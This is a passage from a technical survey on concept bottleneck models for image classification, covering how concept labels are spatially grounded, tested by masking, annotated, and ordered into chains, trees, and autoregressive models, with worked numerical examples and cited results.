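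As Finzel and colleagues note, that rule holds only for teapots that face right. Suppose a picture is 224 pixels wide, with the handle 40 pixels from the left edge, the middle of the pot at 100 and the spout at 165. In the mirror image, the spout is at 59, the middle at 124 and the handle at 184, so "spout right of handle" becomes false although the pot is the same. Many training programs mirror images at random to add variety, which would make this label wrong for the mirrored copies. "Spout and handle on opposite sides of the pot" is a better label because it is true of both versions.

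A scene label such as "symmetrical" describes the whole image. Its local region is every pixel, so, as Raman and colleagues point out, a detector can't use evidence from outside it. A person can still agree or disagree with the label, but they can't use the explanation to find a particular spot to look at. Labels for a bird's overall size, shape or main colour fall in between, because their region is the whole bird and only the background is irrelevant.

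Annotators can record a location in several ways:

| Annotation | What the annotator does | What it is good for | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tick | Says whether the property is present | Scene labels, and basic training for every label | Gives no location |
| Point | Clicks on the middle of the part | Testing location, and relations such as "left of" | Gives no size |
| Box | Draws a rectangle around the part | Parts that vary in size, and relations such as "inside" | Includes background in the corners |
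| Outline | Traces the edge of the part | Thin or irregular parts | Takes the longest |

A point can stand in for a box if the part's relative size is fairly constant. In *What Truly Grounds a Concept?*, Yan, Feng and colleagues (2026) turned CUB's part positions into squares. Each square's side was a percentage of the longer side of the bird's bounding box, from 12% for eyes to 32% for wings. They gave no region to the 34 labels for size, shape and main colour, and trained those with ticks alone.

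### Detectors that use the wrong region

Sinha and Zhang (2025) observe in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* that ordinary training doesn't tie a label to any area of the image. A detector can therefore rely on something that tends to accompany the property. For example, a "wheel" detector can respond to metal.

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues published early evidence of this in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021). They drew heat maps for individual labels in bird models. The map for "wing pattern" covered the entire bird, and the maps for "leg colour", drawn with several methods, all missed the leg. However, they warn that such methods may be poorly suited to bottleneck models. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues also concluded from heat maps, in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End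 Explanation* (2023), that a model can predict a label without seeing the part the label refers to.

Huang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models*, turn these observations into a score. For each label present in an image, they find the brightest point of the heat map and centre a window of 90 × 90 pixels on it. The label counts as a hit if the window contains the annotated position of the corresponding part. They average the hits over images and then over labels.

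Standard bottleneck models scored between 11.7% and 26.2%, depending on the network. If the images were 224 × 224 pixels, the window would cover 16% of the image, and a peak placed at random would hit a part away from the edges about 16% of the time. Some of these models would then have done no better than chance.

Removing the part is a more direct test. In one example from Huang and colleagues, a model gave "grey forehead" a probability of 86.4%, and still gave it 82.7% after they removed the bird's head from the picture. Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model*, found a similar result in models that get their labels from CLIP. According to Saralajew and colleagues, label scores in that test kept 87% to 90% of their value after the researchers deleted the label's region.

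Raman and colleagues propose three measures of whether a detector stays within its region:

- One changes the pixels outside the region in whatever way moves the label score most. This is very strict, since the altered image may look like nothing a camera would produce.
- Another compares real images with the same true label and records the largest difference in score. A single badly misjudged photograph can make this large, even if the detector uses only the right region.
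- The last masks the label's own region, then masks regions that belong to unrelated labels. Only the first mask should change the score much.

The masking test is the easiest to interpret because it compares masking the relevant part with masking an irrelevant one. According to Saralajew and colleagues' summary of the results on CUB, masking either part changed label accuracy by at most 3.5 percentage points in two types of model.

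### Scoring small patches

The most reliable way to tie a label to a region is to limit what the detector can see. Saralajew and colleagues used BagNet, a network in which each position of the output depends on one small square patch of the image. For label i and the patch at position (u, v), the network produces a list of numbers zᵢ(u, v). The label also has a learned list of its own, pᵢ, and its score is

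sᵢ(x) = max over (u, v) of [zᵢ(u, v) · pᵢ] / (‖zᵢ(u, v)‖ ‖pᵢ‖)

The fraction is the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Suppose pᵢ = (1, 0) and an image has three patches with the lists (3, 4), (4, 3) and (0, 5). Their similarities to pᵢ are 0.6, 0.8 and 0, so the label's score is 0.8.

All the evidence for that score comes from the second patch, which can be located without a heat map. In the version with 33-pixel-wide patches, the centres of neighbouring patches are 8 pixels apart. Counting from zero, the patch in column 10 and row 5 is centred 16 + 8 × 10 = 96 pixels from the left and 16 + 8 × 5 = 56 pixels from the top.

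Taking the maximum score over patches suits a label that can be judged from one patch, such as "yellow eye". It suits "mainly white" less well, because a single white patch is weak evidence, and an average over the bird would be better. Taking the maximum also discards positions, so a relation between parts, such as how a "handle" and a "spout" are arranged, has to be computed from the positions of the highest-scoring patches.

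### Adding up evidence from segmented regions

Fixed squares often cut through objects. *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (Eisenberg, Rozner and colleagues, 2025) divides the image into meaningful regions instead. CLIP picks the labels most likely to apply, a second pretrained model draws boxes around the matching objects, and a third turns the boxes into outlines, so nobody has to mark anything by hand.

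The classifier then computes label scores zᵢ for each region i, and from these a score for each class y:

gᵢ,ᵧ = wᵧ · zᵢ + bᵧ

The image's score for the class is a weighted sum over its regions:

class score = Σᵢ αᵢ,ᵧ gᵢ,ᵧ

The weights αᵢ,ᵧ add up to 1. If the bird has a weight of 0.7 and a class score of 3, and the water behind it has a weight of 0.3 and a class score of 1, the total score is 2.1 + 0.3 = 2.4. A person can see that most of the total came from the bird, and can break down the bird's share by label.

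On 3,000 CUB images, keeping only the region with the largest contribution left the predicted species unchanged 90.5% of the time, compared with 68.2% for a random region, so the ranking of regions reflects how the model decides. The evidence for the label names is less convincing. Eisenberg and colleagues compared the labels' contributions with CUB's attributes, and they scored 18.4 on a ranking measure, against 11.2 for random attributes.

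Separating regions also helps when the background is misleading. In the Waterbirds dataset, bird photographs are pasted onto land or water, and most training pictures show a bird in its usual habitat. For the worst-performing combination of bird and background, separating regions gave 72.0% accuracy, compared with 65.1% for the next best label-based model and 92.9% for a method that offers no label-based explanation. The approach fails if the segmentation misses the bird or merges it with the water.

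The region weights come from the network's hidden features, so information that the labels don't capture can influence which regions count. A variant that computes the weights from the label scores did about as well on Waterbirds and is the better choice for anyone who wants a true bottleneck.

### Matching learned example parts

Huang and colleagues use part prototypes, learned lists of numbers that each represent the appearance of a part. The network divides the image into a grid and computes a list of features z for each cell. The activation of prototype pⱼ is its best match anywhere in the grid:

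aⱼ = max over cells z of similarity(z, pⱼ)

Each label's score is a weighted sum of the activations of 2,000 prototypes. The program shows where in the image a label came from by averaging the match maps of the ten prototypes with the largest weights for that label.

This resembles patch scoring, but the network is an ordinary one and each grid cell can contain information from most of the image, so a cell over the head may reflect the tail. Huang and colleagues added training losses to counter this. One trains the features to move with the image when it is flipped or rotated. Another pulls labels for the same part towards the same place and pushes labels for different parts apart. With one common network, the location score rose from 22.6% for a standard bottleneck model to 62.8%, without using any part positions in training.

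Yan and colleagues later tested the same design with a newer network and a different way of drawing the maps. Its location score on CUB was 27.6%, compared with 56.2% for an ordinary sequential bottleneck model. Location scores evidently depend heavily on the network and the mapping method, so they are comparable only within one experiment.

Jeon and colleagues combine prototypes with CLIP, so their method does not need annotated labels. They acknowledge that it inherits CLIP's biases and that CLIP is not designed to identify details within an image.

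### What happens when the patch shrinks

Saralajew and colleagues used patch scoring to find out how much of a bird model's accuracy depends on evidence outside a small area. They cropped the photographs to the bird, trained detectors on class-level labels, and trained a linear classifier to name the species from the label scores alone. The classifier's accuracy measures how much information about the species the scores contain.

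| Area each score can use | Species named from label scores | Label accuracy | Present label ranked above absent one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the image | 72% | 95.8% | 93% |
| Patch 33 pixels wide | 43% | 90.4% | 83% |
| Patch 17 pixels wide | 32% | 84.0% | 80% |
| Patch 9 pixels wide | 16% | 76.2% | 74% |

With the 33-pixel patch, species accuracy is close to the 37.5% that a classifier reached using the true image-level labels. Most of the additional information in the unrestricted model's scores therefore seems to come from wider context. The comparison is imperfect because the unrestricted model was a different network (ResNet50), and Saralajew and colleagues caution that changing the network may alter more than the visible area.

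The fall in label accuracy is harder to interpret. Part of it may be harmless, because a detector that can't recognise the species can't fill in that species' standard labels. But the smallest patches clearly show too little. Always answering "absent" would be more accurate than the 9-pixel detector, since about 80% of the labels are absent.

The sizes of the parts help explain this. If a bird fills a 224-pixel image, the squares that Yan and colleagues used are about 27 pixels wide for an eye, 40 for a crown, 63 for a belly and 72 for a wing. A 33-pixel patch can contain a whole eye but less than half the width of a wing. That may be enough to identify a "brown wing", but not the wing's shape.

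### Wing labels predicted from the head

A small patch guarantees that the evidence comes from one place, but possibly the wrong one. Saralajew and colleagues checked this for the 33-pixel model by measuring how often the winning patch was centred within about 34 pixels of the right part. They counted a label only if it was present and correctly predicted and its part was visible.

| Part the label describes | Trained on class-level labels | Trained on image-level labels |
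|---|---|---|
| Head or bill | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| Body | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Wing | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| Tail | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Leg | 0.03 | 0.04 |

With class-level labels, the model mostly used the head to predict properties of the body, wings and tail. The head is a good way to recognise the species, and class-level labels can be predicted from the species alone. Image-level labels weaken this shortcut, because two birds of one species can have different belly labels even though their heads look alike.

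Image-level labels are only a partial remedy. Even with them, the model did no better on tails and legs than guessing, since a random point would fall within 34 pixels of a given position about 7% of the time. Saralajew and colleagues also compared labels that share a description but belong to different parts, such as a white throat and a white belly. The winning patch was closer to the correct part 57% of the time with image-level labels and 52% with class-level labels, compared with 50% for guessing.

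### Hiding the part

A peak's location doesn't show how much the score depends on what is there, so Saralajew and colleagues blurred the part described by each label present in the image. For comparison, they also blurred a random area and an unrelated part.

In the 33-pixel model trained on class-level labels, blurring the part a label describes lowered the label's score by 0.44 on average, on a scale from −1 to 1. Blurring an unrelated part lowered it by about 0.28, and blurring a random area by about 0.08. The scores therefore respond to local evidence, but much of that evidence comes from the wrong part. Hiding the head lowered the scores of head labels by 0.76, while hiding another part lowered the scores of that part's labels by only 0.14.

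The researchers ran the same test on a concept embedding model, which passes a list of internal numbers for each label to the class predictor instead of a single score. Hiding the part a label describes lowered the label's probability by 0.034, barely more than hiding an unrelated part did. Yet the predicted species changed in 19.4% of cases, and the label scores would not explain why.

Small changes in probability can mislead, because when a probability is near 0.99, the underlying score can fall considerably without changing it much. Yan and colleagues measured the scores before they were converted to probabilities. For a model of the same type on CUB, hiding the correct part had a larger effect than hiding a similar area elsewhere on the bird in 68% of cases, which is better than the 50% expected by chance but still poor.

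### Marking regions on a few images

Annotated regions can also guide training directly. The model of Yan and colleagues computes an evidence value for each label in every cell of a 16 × 16 grid and averages the values to get the label's score. Three additional losses use the marked regions:

- The features inside a region must match the region's own label better than other labels.
- The evidence must be positive inside the region and negative outside it.
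- When the program blurs the region, the label's score must fall more than when it blurs a different part of similar size.

On CUB, the location score rose from 17.8% without these losses to 98.4% with them. Species accuracy stayed at about 86% and the labels did not become more accurate, so the losses helped only by changing where the evidence came from.

Only a few images need marking. With regions marked on 5% of the training images (200 pictures for CUB), the location score was already 81.7%. Clicking 15 points on each of 200 pictures takes 3,000 clicks, or less than two hours at two seconds per click. On photographs of historic buildings, boxes on 53 images raised the score from 49% to 78%.

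The experiment also shows why location alone is a weak test. Without the blurring loss, the model scored 98.2% for location on CUB, but hiding the right part affected the label more than hiding another area in only 66.6% of cases, almost the same as with no region training at all (66.3%). Adding the blurring loss raised this share to 96.1%. A heat map can highlight the right part while the score depends largely on other areas, because each grid cell of an ordinary network can encode distant parts of the image.

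### When evidence from elsewhere is legitimate

Raman and colleagues argue that a detector should use only the region its label describes. If the "red fruit" detector relies on a fruit bowl, the label no longer explains anything, even if the bowl makes the prediction more accurate.

Taken literally, this rule is too strict for a model that people will use. A yellow patch could be a throat or a belly, and a person can tell which only by seeing the bird around it. To judge whether a wing is yellow or is white and only looks yellow in evening light, a person will compare it with the rest of the photograph. Judging "bill longer than head" requires seeing both the bill and the head. Saralajew and colleagues suggest a more practical standard, that the evidence should match what a user expects the label to depend on.

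Under that standard, a detector may use context to help find or interpret the part, but not in place of the part. Suppose a gull's belly is hidden behind a rock, and the detector outputs 0.95 for "white belly" because the head belongs to a white-bellied species. The guess is probably right and may help the model name the bird, but "cannot tell" is the better output because nobody can check the guess against the picture.

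Two edited images can show whether a "white belly" detector uses the head only to locate the belly or also to recognise the species. The first image keeps the belly but swaps in the head of another species, and the second keeps the head but changes the belly's colour. If the detector uses the head only to locate the belly, its score should stay about the same in the first image and fall in the second. A detector that recognises the species will fail both tests.

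### Matching the patch and the annotation to the label

The findings above suggest the following procedure:

1. For each label, write down what a person has to see to judge it: one part, several parts or the whole image.
2. Shrink a few dozen pictures to the size that the network receives, and measure that region in pixels. If an eye is only four pixels wide, use larger images or drop the label.
3. Choose the patch size. For a plain colour, the patch can be smaller than the part. For a shape or pattern, it should cover the whole part with a small margin. Try the next size up as well, and keep it only if it predicts image-level labels better.
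4. Collect ticks for individual images, then mark regions on about 5% of them. Use points if the part's relative size is stable, boxes if it varies and outlines if a box would contain mostly background.
5. Measure location separately for each part, because a good average can hide a complete failure on tails. Then hide the part, and compare the effect with hiding an equal area elsewhere on the object.
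6. If the peak is in the wrong place, mark more images. If the peak is right but hiding the part has little effect, use smaller patches or add a blurring loss.

The table applies this to five labels. The pixel sizes assume that the object fills a 224-pixel image, and the recommendations are starting points to test in a pilot.

| Label | Area the detector needs | Location to annotate | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
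| Yellow eye | Patch of about 33 pixels | Point on the eye | Hide the eye |
| Striped wing | Patch of about 80 pixels | Point on the wing, or an outline if its size varies | Hide the wing, then hide the head |
| Bill longer than head | Bill and head together | Points at both ends of each | Shorten the bill in an edited image |
| Spout and handle on opposite sides | Separate patches for each part, plus their positions | Points on the spout, the handle and the middle of the pot | Mirror the image, which should change nothing |
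| Symmetrical building front | Whole image | None | Alter one half of the building |

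## Choosing labels by their place in a chain of reasoning

Many labels can only be judged after others. A person has to find a teapot's spout and handle before judging "spout and handle on opposite sides", and a doctor reading an ultrasound scan has to find the thigh bone before measuring its angle. Putting such labels in order lets a model use the earlier ones when it predicts the later ones. It also makes a decision easier to check, because a person can go through the steps in order and stop at the first one that looks wrong.

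### A criterion for which label comes first

Li, Zia and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Supervision with Intermediate Concepts*, give a formal criterion. An earlier label has to be a strict necessary condition of the later one, which means that some fixed function T computes the earlier label from the later one:

y_earlier = T(y_later)

In one of their examples, "container" comes before "cup". Every cup is a container, so "cup" implies "container", but "container" doesn't imply "cup" because the object could be a bottle. A chain that meets the criterion therefore runs from broad labels to specific ones. The labels in CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, meet the criterion exactly because each of the 100 classes belongs to only one of 20 broader groups.

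The labels that Li and colleagues used for cars do not meet this condition. Their chain starts with the direction the car is facing, followed by which parts of the car are visible. The exact direction cannot be computed from the visible parts, because if they are all on the car's left side, the car could be facing anywhere within a range of directions.

For such cases they relax the criterion. For every value c of the later label, the most likely value of the earlier label must have a probability of at least 1 − ε:

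max P(y_earlier | y_later = c) ≥ 1 − ε

Setting ε to 0 gives the strict version. If "black cap" comes before the species in the chain, and 5% of the photographs of one tern species don't show the cap, that species needs an ε of 0.05. If another species has a red breast in 60% of its photographs and a brown one in the rest, "red breast" needs an ε of 0.4, which makes it a poor candidate for an earlier label. Class-level labels hide this problem because they make ε equal to 0 whatever the photographs show.

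The criterion suits a network that can still use the image at the later steps. If a model computes the later label from the earlier ones alone, it needs the reverse: the earlier labels must determine the later one, y_later = T(y_earlier). Organ outlines determine a label such as "symmetrical", but knowing that an object is a "container" is not enough to label it a "cup". A coarse-to-fine chain therefore needs new evidence at every step, either from additional labels or from the image.

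### Training successive layers on successive labels

Li and colleagues used their criterion to decide where in a network to predict each label. They attached small output branches to some of the hidden layers, with earlier labels at shallower layers, and trained each branch to predict its label. As in joint training, they minimised a weighted sum of all the losses.

A small example shows why this can help. Take a network with one hidden value h, where the correct rule is

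h = max(0, 3x − 2), y = max(0, h − 7)

For the training inputs 1, 2 and 3, the output y is always 0. The rule h = max(0, x − 1), y = max(0, 3h − 10) also gives 0 for all three, but at x = 4 it gives 0 where the correct answer is 3. Training on y alone can't tell the two rules apart. Training on h as well can, because the correct values of h are 1, 4 and 7, while the wrong rule gives 0, 1 and 2. (The paper prints different values for h, which don't follow from its own formula, but the argument still holds.)

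On CIFAR-100, a 20-layer network trained only on the 100 classes got 23.3% of the test images wrong. Adding the broader groups at the last layer made no difference. Adding them at layer 16 lowered the error to 22.5%, and replacing them with random groups raised it to 27.5%.

The gains were larger on cars, where the network had to locate points such as the corners of the windscreen. It learned four kinds of label in order: the car's direction, which points are visible, their positions in three dimensions and their positions in the picture. Li and colleagues trained it on 600,000 computer-generated images and tested it on about 2,000 real photographs. It located 85.0% of the points correctly, compared with 80.6% when all four labels were at the last layer. Swapping the middle two labels reduced accuracy only slightly, to 84.5%, but reversing the whole order reduced it to 25.6%. The illogical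 order may not be the main reason for this drop, because reversing the labels also makes the shallow layers predict exact positions before the network has combined information from across the image.

These experiments are mainly of historical interest for explanation, because the final answer doesn't depend on the intermediate labels. Changing the label "container" would not change the answer "cup".

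### Outline, judge, decide: a model for ultrasound scans

Lin, Feragen and colleagues (2022), in *I saw, I conceived, I concluded*, built a chain in which the answer does depend on the earlier steps. Doctors measure a fetus on ultrasound images called standard planes, which have to show the right anatomy from the right angle. A usable image of the femur, or thigh bone, shows both ends of the bone clearly. The bone must also lie at less than 45° to the horizontal and fill more than half of the image. The model checks these requirements in three stages:

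1. **Outline the anatomy.** A network estimates, for each pixel, the probability that it belongs to each of 13 structures, such as the femur or the stomach bubble, or to the background. The program multiplies the image by each of these 14 maps. A pixel with a brightness of 200 and a 90% probability of being femur has a brightness of 180 in the femur's copy, while one with a 5% probability has a brightness of 10. Each copy therefore shows one structure, including its texture, and little else.
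2. **Judge the properties.** Another network takes all 14 copies and predicts 27 properties. Eight are yes-or-no labels for angle, size in the image and symmetry. The other 19 are scores for how clearly a structure is visible or how well a doctor could place a measuring point.
3. **Decide.** A small network predicts the final class from the properties.

The second stage needs all the copies at once because some properties involve several structures. To determine whether a head scan is symmetrical, for example, the network has to compare the organs on both sides.

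When labels are ordered, a later label may not apply to every image. A head scan doesn't show the femur, for example, so it has no femur angle to record. Lin and colleagues record such labels as 0 and change the ordinary answers from 0 and 1 to 0.01 and 0.99, so that "no" differs from "not applicable". A separate "not applicable" answer would be easier to read, and a small prediction error could not turn "no" into "not applicable" or the reverse.

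#### Data and accuracy

The dataset has 2,666 images from the third trimester of pregnancy. Each shows the fetus's head, abdomen or femur, or the mother's cervix. There are eight classes, one for standard planes and one for non-standard planes of each area. One doctor annotated the images, and two specialists checked a selection. To avoid leakage, the researchers trained each stage independently on the correct labels from the stage before. They repeated the experiment with ten random splits of the patients.

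| Model | Accuracy over all images | Average accuracy over the eight classes |
|---|---|---|
| Same network, no intermediate labels | 88.2% | 58.8% |
| Ordinary bottleneck, properties only | 86.7% | 59.2% |
| Outlines only | 89.9% | 63.1% |
| Outlines, then properties | 88.2% | 65.1% |
| Full model | 88.6% | 66.5% |

The full model is barely better than the network without labels over all images, but almost 8 points better when every class counts equally. The classes are uneven, with 687 standard images of the cervix and only 65 of the head, so the gain comes mainly from the rarer classes. An average of 66.5% is still low for a tool meant to tell doctors whether a scan is usable.

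The model with outlines alone had the highest accuracy over all images. Adding the properties lowered that accuracy but raised the average accuracy across classes. The properties also give the user a reason for rejecting a scan, such as a femur at too steep an angle, which outlines alone do not provide.

The full model differs from the row above it by one extra number, which summarises pairs of yes-or-no properties. If ĉᵢ is the predicted probability of property i and ωᵢ is a weight that a small network computes for it, the summary is

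c̄ = Σ ωᵢωⱼĉᵢĉⱼ / Σ ωᵢωⱼ

with both sums running over pairs of different properties. If only "head symmetrical" (0.9) and "head fills half the image" (0.8) have weights above zero, c̄ is 0.72. The final stage receives the square root, 0.85, along with the 27 properties. A user can look up which pairs had large weights, though this is harder to follow than a single property.

#### Correcting an outline or a property

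To test whether the properties depended on the anatomy, Lin and colleagues painted over an organ with nearby texture. Its visibility score, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, should then fall to 0. For the umbilical vein, the average score was 0.02 with the full model and 0.15 with the ordinary bottleneck. For the stomach bubble, the scores were 0.54 and 0.68, so both models still reported an organ that was no longer there. The researchers suggest setting an organ's visibility to 0 whenever the first stage finds no outline for it, but they did not test this rule.

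In one of their examples, a correction passed through the whole chain. The model had failed to detect the fossa posterior, a region at the back of the head, and scored its visibility at 0.02. A standard head image should not show this region, so missing it can make a bad scan look usable. When an expert added the outline, the visibility score rose to 0.92 and the predicted class became correct. Changing the visibility score directly, without changing the outline, also corrected the class.

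On average, though, correcting outlines barely raised accuracy, because the predicted outlines were already good. Replacing every predicted outline with the annotated one raised accuracy over all images from 88.6% to 89.0%, which is well within the variation between splits. Correcting properties helped more. Clinicians in a pilot test said that outlines helped them decide quickly, but that properties were much easier to correct. Ticking a box is faster than redrawing an organ, so it makes sense to show the outlines as evidence and let people make most corrections to the properties.

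### Trees of yes-or-no labels

The ultrasound model predicts all its properties for every image, whereas a decision tree predicts only the properties on one path, with each answer determining the next question. *Explainable Observer-Classifier for Explainable Binary Decisions* (Alaniz and Akata, 2019) trains two networks to build such a path. The first network selects an attribute, such as "stripes", without receiving the image. The second receives the image and outputs yes or no for that attribute. The first network then updates its class prediction and selects another attribute, until the prediction is confident enough or the network reaches a maximum number of steps.

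The training loss sums the class loss over all steps, which favours questions that narrow down the classes early. It also includes a label loss, but only for the attributes that the network selects, so the model can ignore attributes that are hard to detect.

| Images | Ordinary decision tree on predicted attributes | Alaniz and Akata's model | Best network without labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals (AwA2) | 73.9% | 89.8% | 96.0% |
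| Objects and animals (aPY) | 59.9% | 76.7% | 88.8% |
| Birds (CUB) | 4.9% | 44.7% | 80.1% |

A short path works fairly well for animals but not for birds. Similar bird species differ in only a few attributes, and a yes-or-no answer can't express doubt about a partly hidden wing.

Even a short, readable path can contain bad labels. In the tree for the animal photographs, the first question was whether the animal eats meat. This splits the classes well, but a portrait of an animal doesn't show its diet. Anyone building a tree should remove such labels before training, because training rewards them if they separate the classes.

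Alaniz and Akata show how one wrong answer can change the result. Two photographs of tigers followed the same path for five questions. On the sixth, about stripes, the answer for a white tiger was "no stripes", and the predicted class became "lion". A person who sees the path can find the mistake immediately. Across the animal photographs, 97% of the answers matched the human annotations when the final class was right and 84% when it was wrong, so a wrong answer on the path is a useful warning. On birds, the figures were 75% and 72%, a difference too small to help much.

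### Different labels at each branch

*Concept Flow Models* (Wang and Paschke, 2026) also uses a tree, but each branch point weighs together its own set of labels. The method builds the tree by averaging CLIP's representations of the images in each class and repeatedly merging the most similar classes, then removes branch points that separate their classes poorly. A language model names the remaining groups and suggests labels, and a selection step keeps the labels that best distinguish the classes.

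At each branch point, the model scores the local labels and turns the scores into probabilities for the next branches. Multiplying the probabilities along a path, with a small adjustment for each class, gives the probability of the class at its end. For a photograph of a cat, labels such as "fur texture" first favor "animal" over "vehicle". Labels such as "pointed ears" then rule out frogs, birds and deer, and others separate cats from dogs and horses. In a flat model with a similar list, "vehicle body paint" and "side doors" were among the labels that contributed to "cat", whereas the tree keeps those labels on the vehicle branch.

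| | Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | Birds (CUB) |
|---|---|---|
| LaBo (flat list): accuracy | 90.9% | 65.1% |
| LaBo: labels used per class | 58 | 358 |
| Concept Flow Model: accuracy | 91.6% | 65.7% |
| Concept Flow Model: labels used per class | 7 | 109 |
| Flat list of random phrases: accuracy | 89.2% | 52.2% |
| Tree with random phrases: accuracy | 76.5% | 47.1% |

The tree matches the flat list's accuracy while using far fewer labels per class. A person can easily check seven labels, but the bird model has 109, which is still too many to verify in full. Random phrases work less well in the tree than in a flat list because they depend on combining many phrases arithmetically, and each branch point has too few.

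Deeper trees were less accurate. With a fixed total number of labels, adding branch points leaves fewer labels at each one, and errors accumulate along the path. Branching alone barely reduces accuracy. When Wang and Paschke kept the branches but removed the labels, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 94.7%, about the same as that of a simple classifier on the full image representation. The shortage of useful labels at each branch point therefore seems to be the main cause of the lost accuracy.

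The tree is also fixed, which is awkward when classes belong to several groups at once. The labels on the path can be wrong even though the path looks logical. For a photograph of a belted kingfisher, the model used the label "orange streaks", which the bird in the picture did not have.

### How an error spreads and a correction travels

The traffic signs show what happens when an early step goes wrong. Suppose a tree first decides whether a sign is round or triangular. If it is round, the tree decides whether it is red or blue, and if it is red, whether it has a white bar. A camera photographs a "no entry" sign at a bad angle, and the model assigns these invented probabilities:

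- Round 0.3, triangular 0.7
- If round: red 0.95, blue 0.05
- If round and red: white bar 0.9, no bar 0.1

The probability of "no entry" is 0.3 × 0.95 × 0.9 ≈ 0.26. All triangular signs in this example are warnings, so "warning" has a probability of 0.7 and the classifier chooses it, even though the later steps were correct and nearly certain. If a person sets "round" to 1, the probability of "no entry" rises to 0.95 × 0.9 ≈ 0.86.

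Now suppose the person confirms the white bar but doesn't correct the shape. The probability of "no entry" rises only to 0.3 × 0.95 × 1 ≈ 0.29, so the answer is still "warning". The bar is excellent evidence that the sign isn't a triangular warning, but the tree can't use it at the first branch. People using such a model should check the path from the beginning and correct the earliest mistake.

#### Letting a later label revise an earlier one

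An autoregressive model predicts the labels one after another and can use a later correction to revise an earlier label. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, predict each label from the image and all the labels before it:

p(c | x) = p(c₁ | x) × p(c₂ | x, c₁) × … × p(c_K | x, c₁, …, c_{K−1})

An autoregressive model helps when labels exclude each other. If "fur" and "scales" each have a probability of 0.5, a model that treats them as independent assigns a 25% chance to the animal having both. An autoregressive model can learn that an animal with fur has no scales. To classify an image, the program draws 200 sets of labels from the autoregressive model's probabilities, predicts the class from each set and averages the predictions.

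A correction directly affects the labels that come after it. To update the earlier ones, the program gives more weight to the sets of labels that make the corrected value likely. In the traffic sign example, a round sign has a white bar with a probability of 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855, if blue signs never have one. Suppose the model has also learned that triangular signs have a bar 1% of the time. After a person confirms the bar, the probability that the sign is round becomes

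(0.3 × 0.855) / (0.3 × 0.855 + 0.7 × 0.01) ≈ 0.97

The same correction that failed in the tree now also corrects the shape.

On CUB, the autoregressive model got all 112 labels right for 81.4% of the images, compared with 68.0% for a similar model with independent labels. Species accuracy rose from 79.5% to 81.7%. The labels were class-level, so all images of a species shared the same ones. The autoregressive model's near-equal scores on labels and species suggest that it often inferred all the labels from the species. The test therefore doesn't show that its labels describe individual pictures more accurately. Total training time also about doubled.

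A chain puts the labels in a fixed order, but people can correct them in any order. Park avoids this problem by replacing the chain with a set of profiles, each a typical combination of labels. A correction makes the profiles that agree with it more likely, which updates all the other labels at once. Suppose a "mostly black" and a "mostly brown" profile are equally likely. In the first, the probability of a black crown is 0.9 and that of a black throat is 0.8. In the second, they are 0.1 and 0.2. The overall probability of a black throat starts at 0.5. Once a person confirms the black crown, the profiles' weights become 0.9 and 0.1, and the probability of a black throat rises to 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74.

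After five corrections on CUB, Park's model named the species correctly 96.9% of the time, compared with 76.8% for a model with independent labels. Class-level labels probably inflate this gain too, because a few correct answers can nearly identify the species. On CIFAR-100, where software produced the intermediate labels, Park's model averaged 51.0% accuracy over all the correction steps, compared with 45.2% for the model with independent labels.

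#### Relations set in advance

Designers can also specify the relations between labels instead of having the model learn them. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes a network with only the connections its designers choose, so a correction can spread to related labels without changing unrelated ones. Within each group of mutually exclusive labels, the probabilities add up to 1.

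*Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses the relation between broad and narrow labels. If a person switches off "animal", the program also switches off "dog" and every other label under "animal". This follows from Li and colleagues' strict criterion, since a dog must be an animal. Switching on "animal" should not switch on "dog", because an animal may not be a dog.

A wrong correction also spreads to other labels. Someone who switches off "animal" by mistake removes dozens of correct labels with one click. The program should therefore show which other labels have changed and keep any that the person has already confirmed.

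Labels can also be ranked only to show people which to check first. *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) ranks them by how much each adds to the labels already on the list. On face photographs, correcting the first three of 40 labels was enough for near-perfect accuracy. On a harder dataset, accuracy began to recover only after about 125 corrections, which no user would make for a single image.

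### Asking multimodal models for features or rules

General-purpose models that accept both images and text can write out a chain of reasoning without special training. *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone* (Quiles-Ramírez, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether writing out their reasoning helps them classify images. Four models received one or five example images for each of two to four classes, followed by a new image to classify. The images showed flowers, pets, everyday objects or textures. The models had to give either the class alone or the class with one of four kinds of explanation.

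For the feature list, a model had to name the smallest set of visible features that supported its answer. For the rules, it had to list the features, write if–then rules based on the example images and choose the rule that best fitted the new image. In the most formal version, it had to write definitions in description logic, a language for stating exactly which properties place something in a class.

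| Requested output | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemma 4 26B | Qwen3 VL 8B | LLaMA 4 Scout | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class only | 96.9% | 94.4% | 95.1% | 88.5% | 93.8% |
| Short explanation | 97.2% | 94.1% | 92.7% | 90.3% | 93.6% |
| Visible features | 96.9% | 93.1% | 93.8% | 88.5% | 93.1% |
| Features and if–then rules | 95.8% | 94.4% | 92.4% | 86.5% | 92.3% |
| Description logic | 96.2% | 92.4% | 83.0% | 88.9% | 90.1% |

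Explanations did not improve average accuracy, and more formal ones lowered it. Listing features lowered it by less than one percentage point, a small loss if someone needs to read them. Most of the drop with description logic came from Qwen3 VL 8B, the smallest model in the test. Without that model, the average would have fallen only from 93.3% to 92.5%. Accuracy rose in some cases, such as on textures, where LLaMA 4 Scout improved from 76.4% to 86.1% with description logic. The models tested are small or older, so stronger ones may not lose accuracy.

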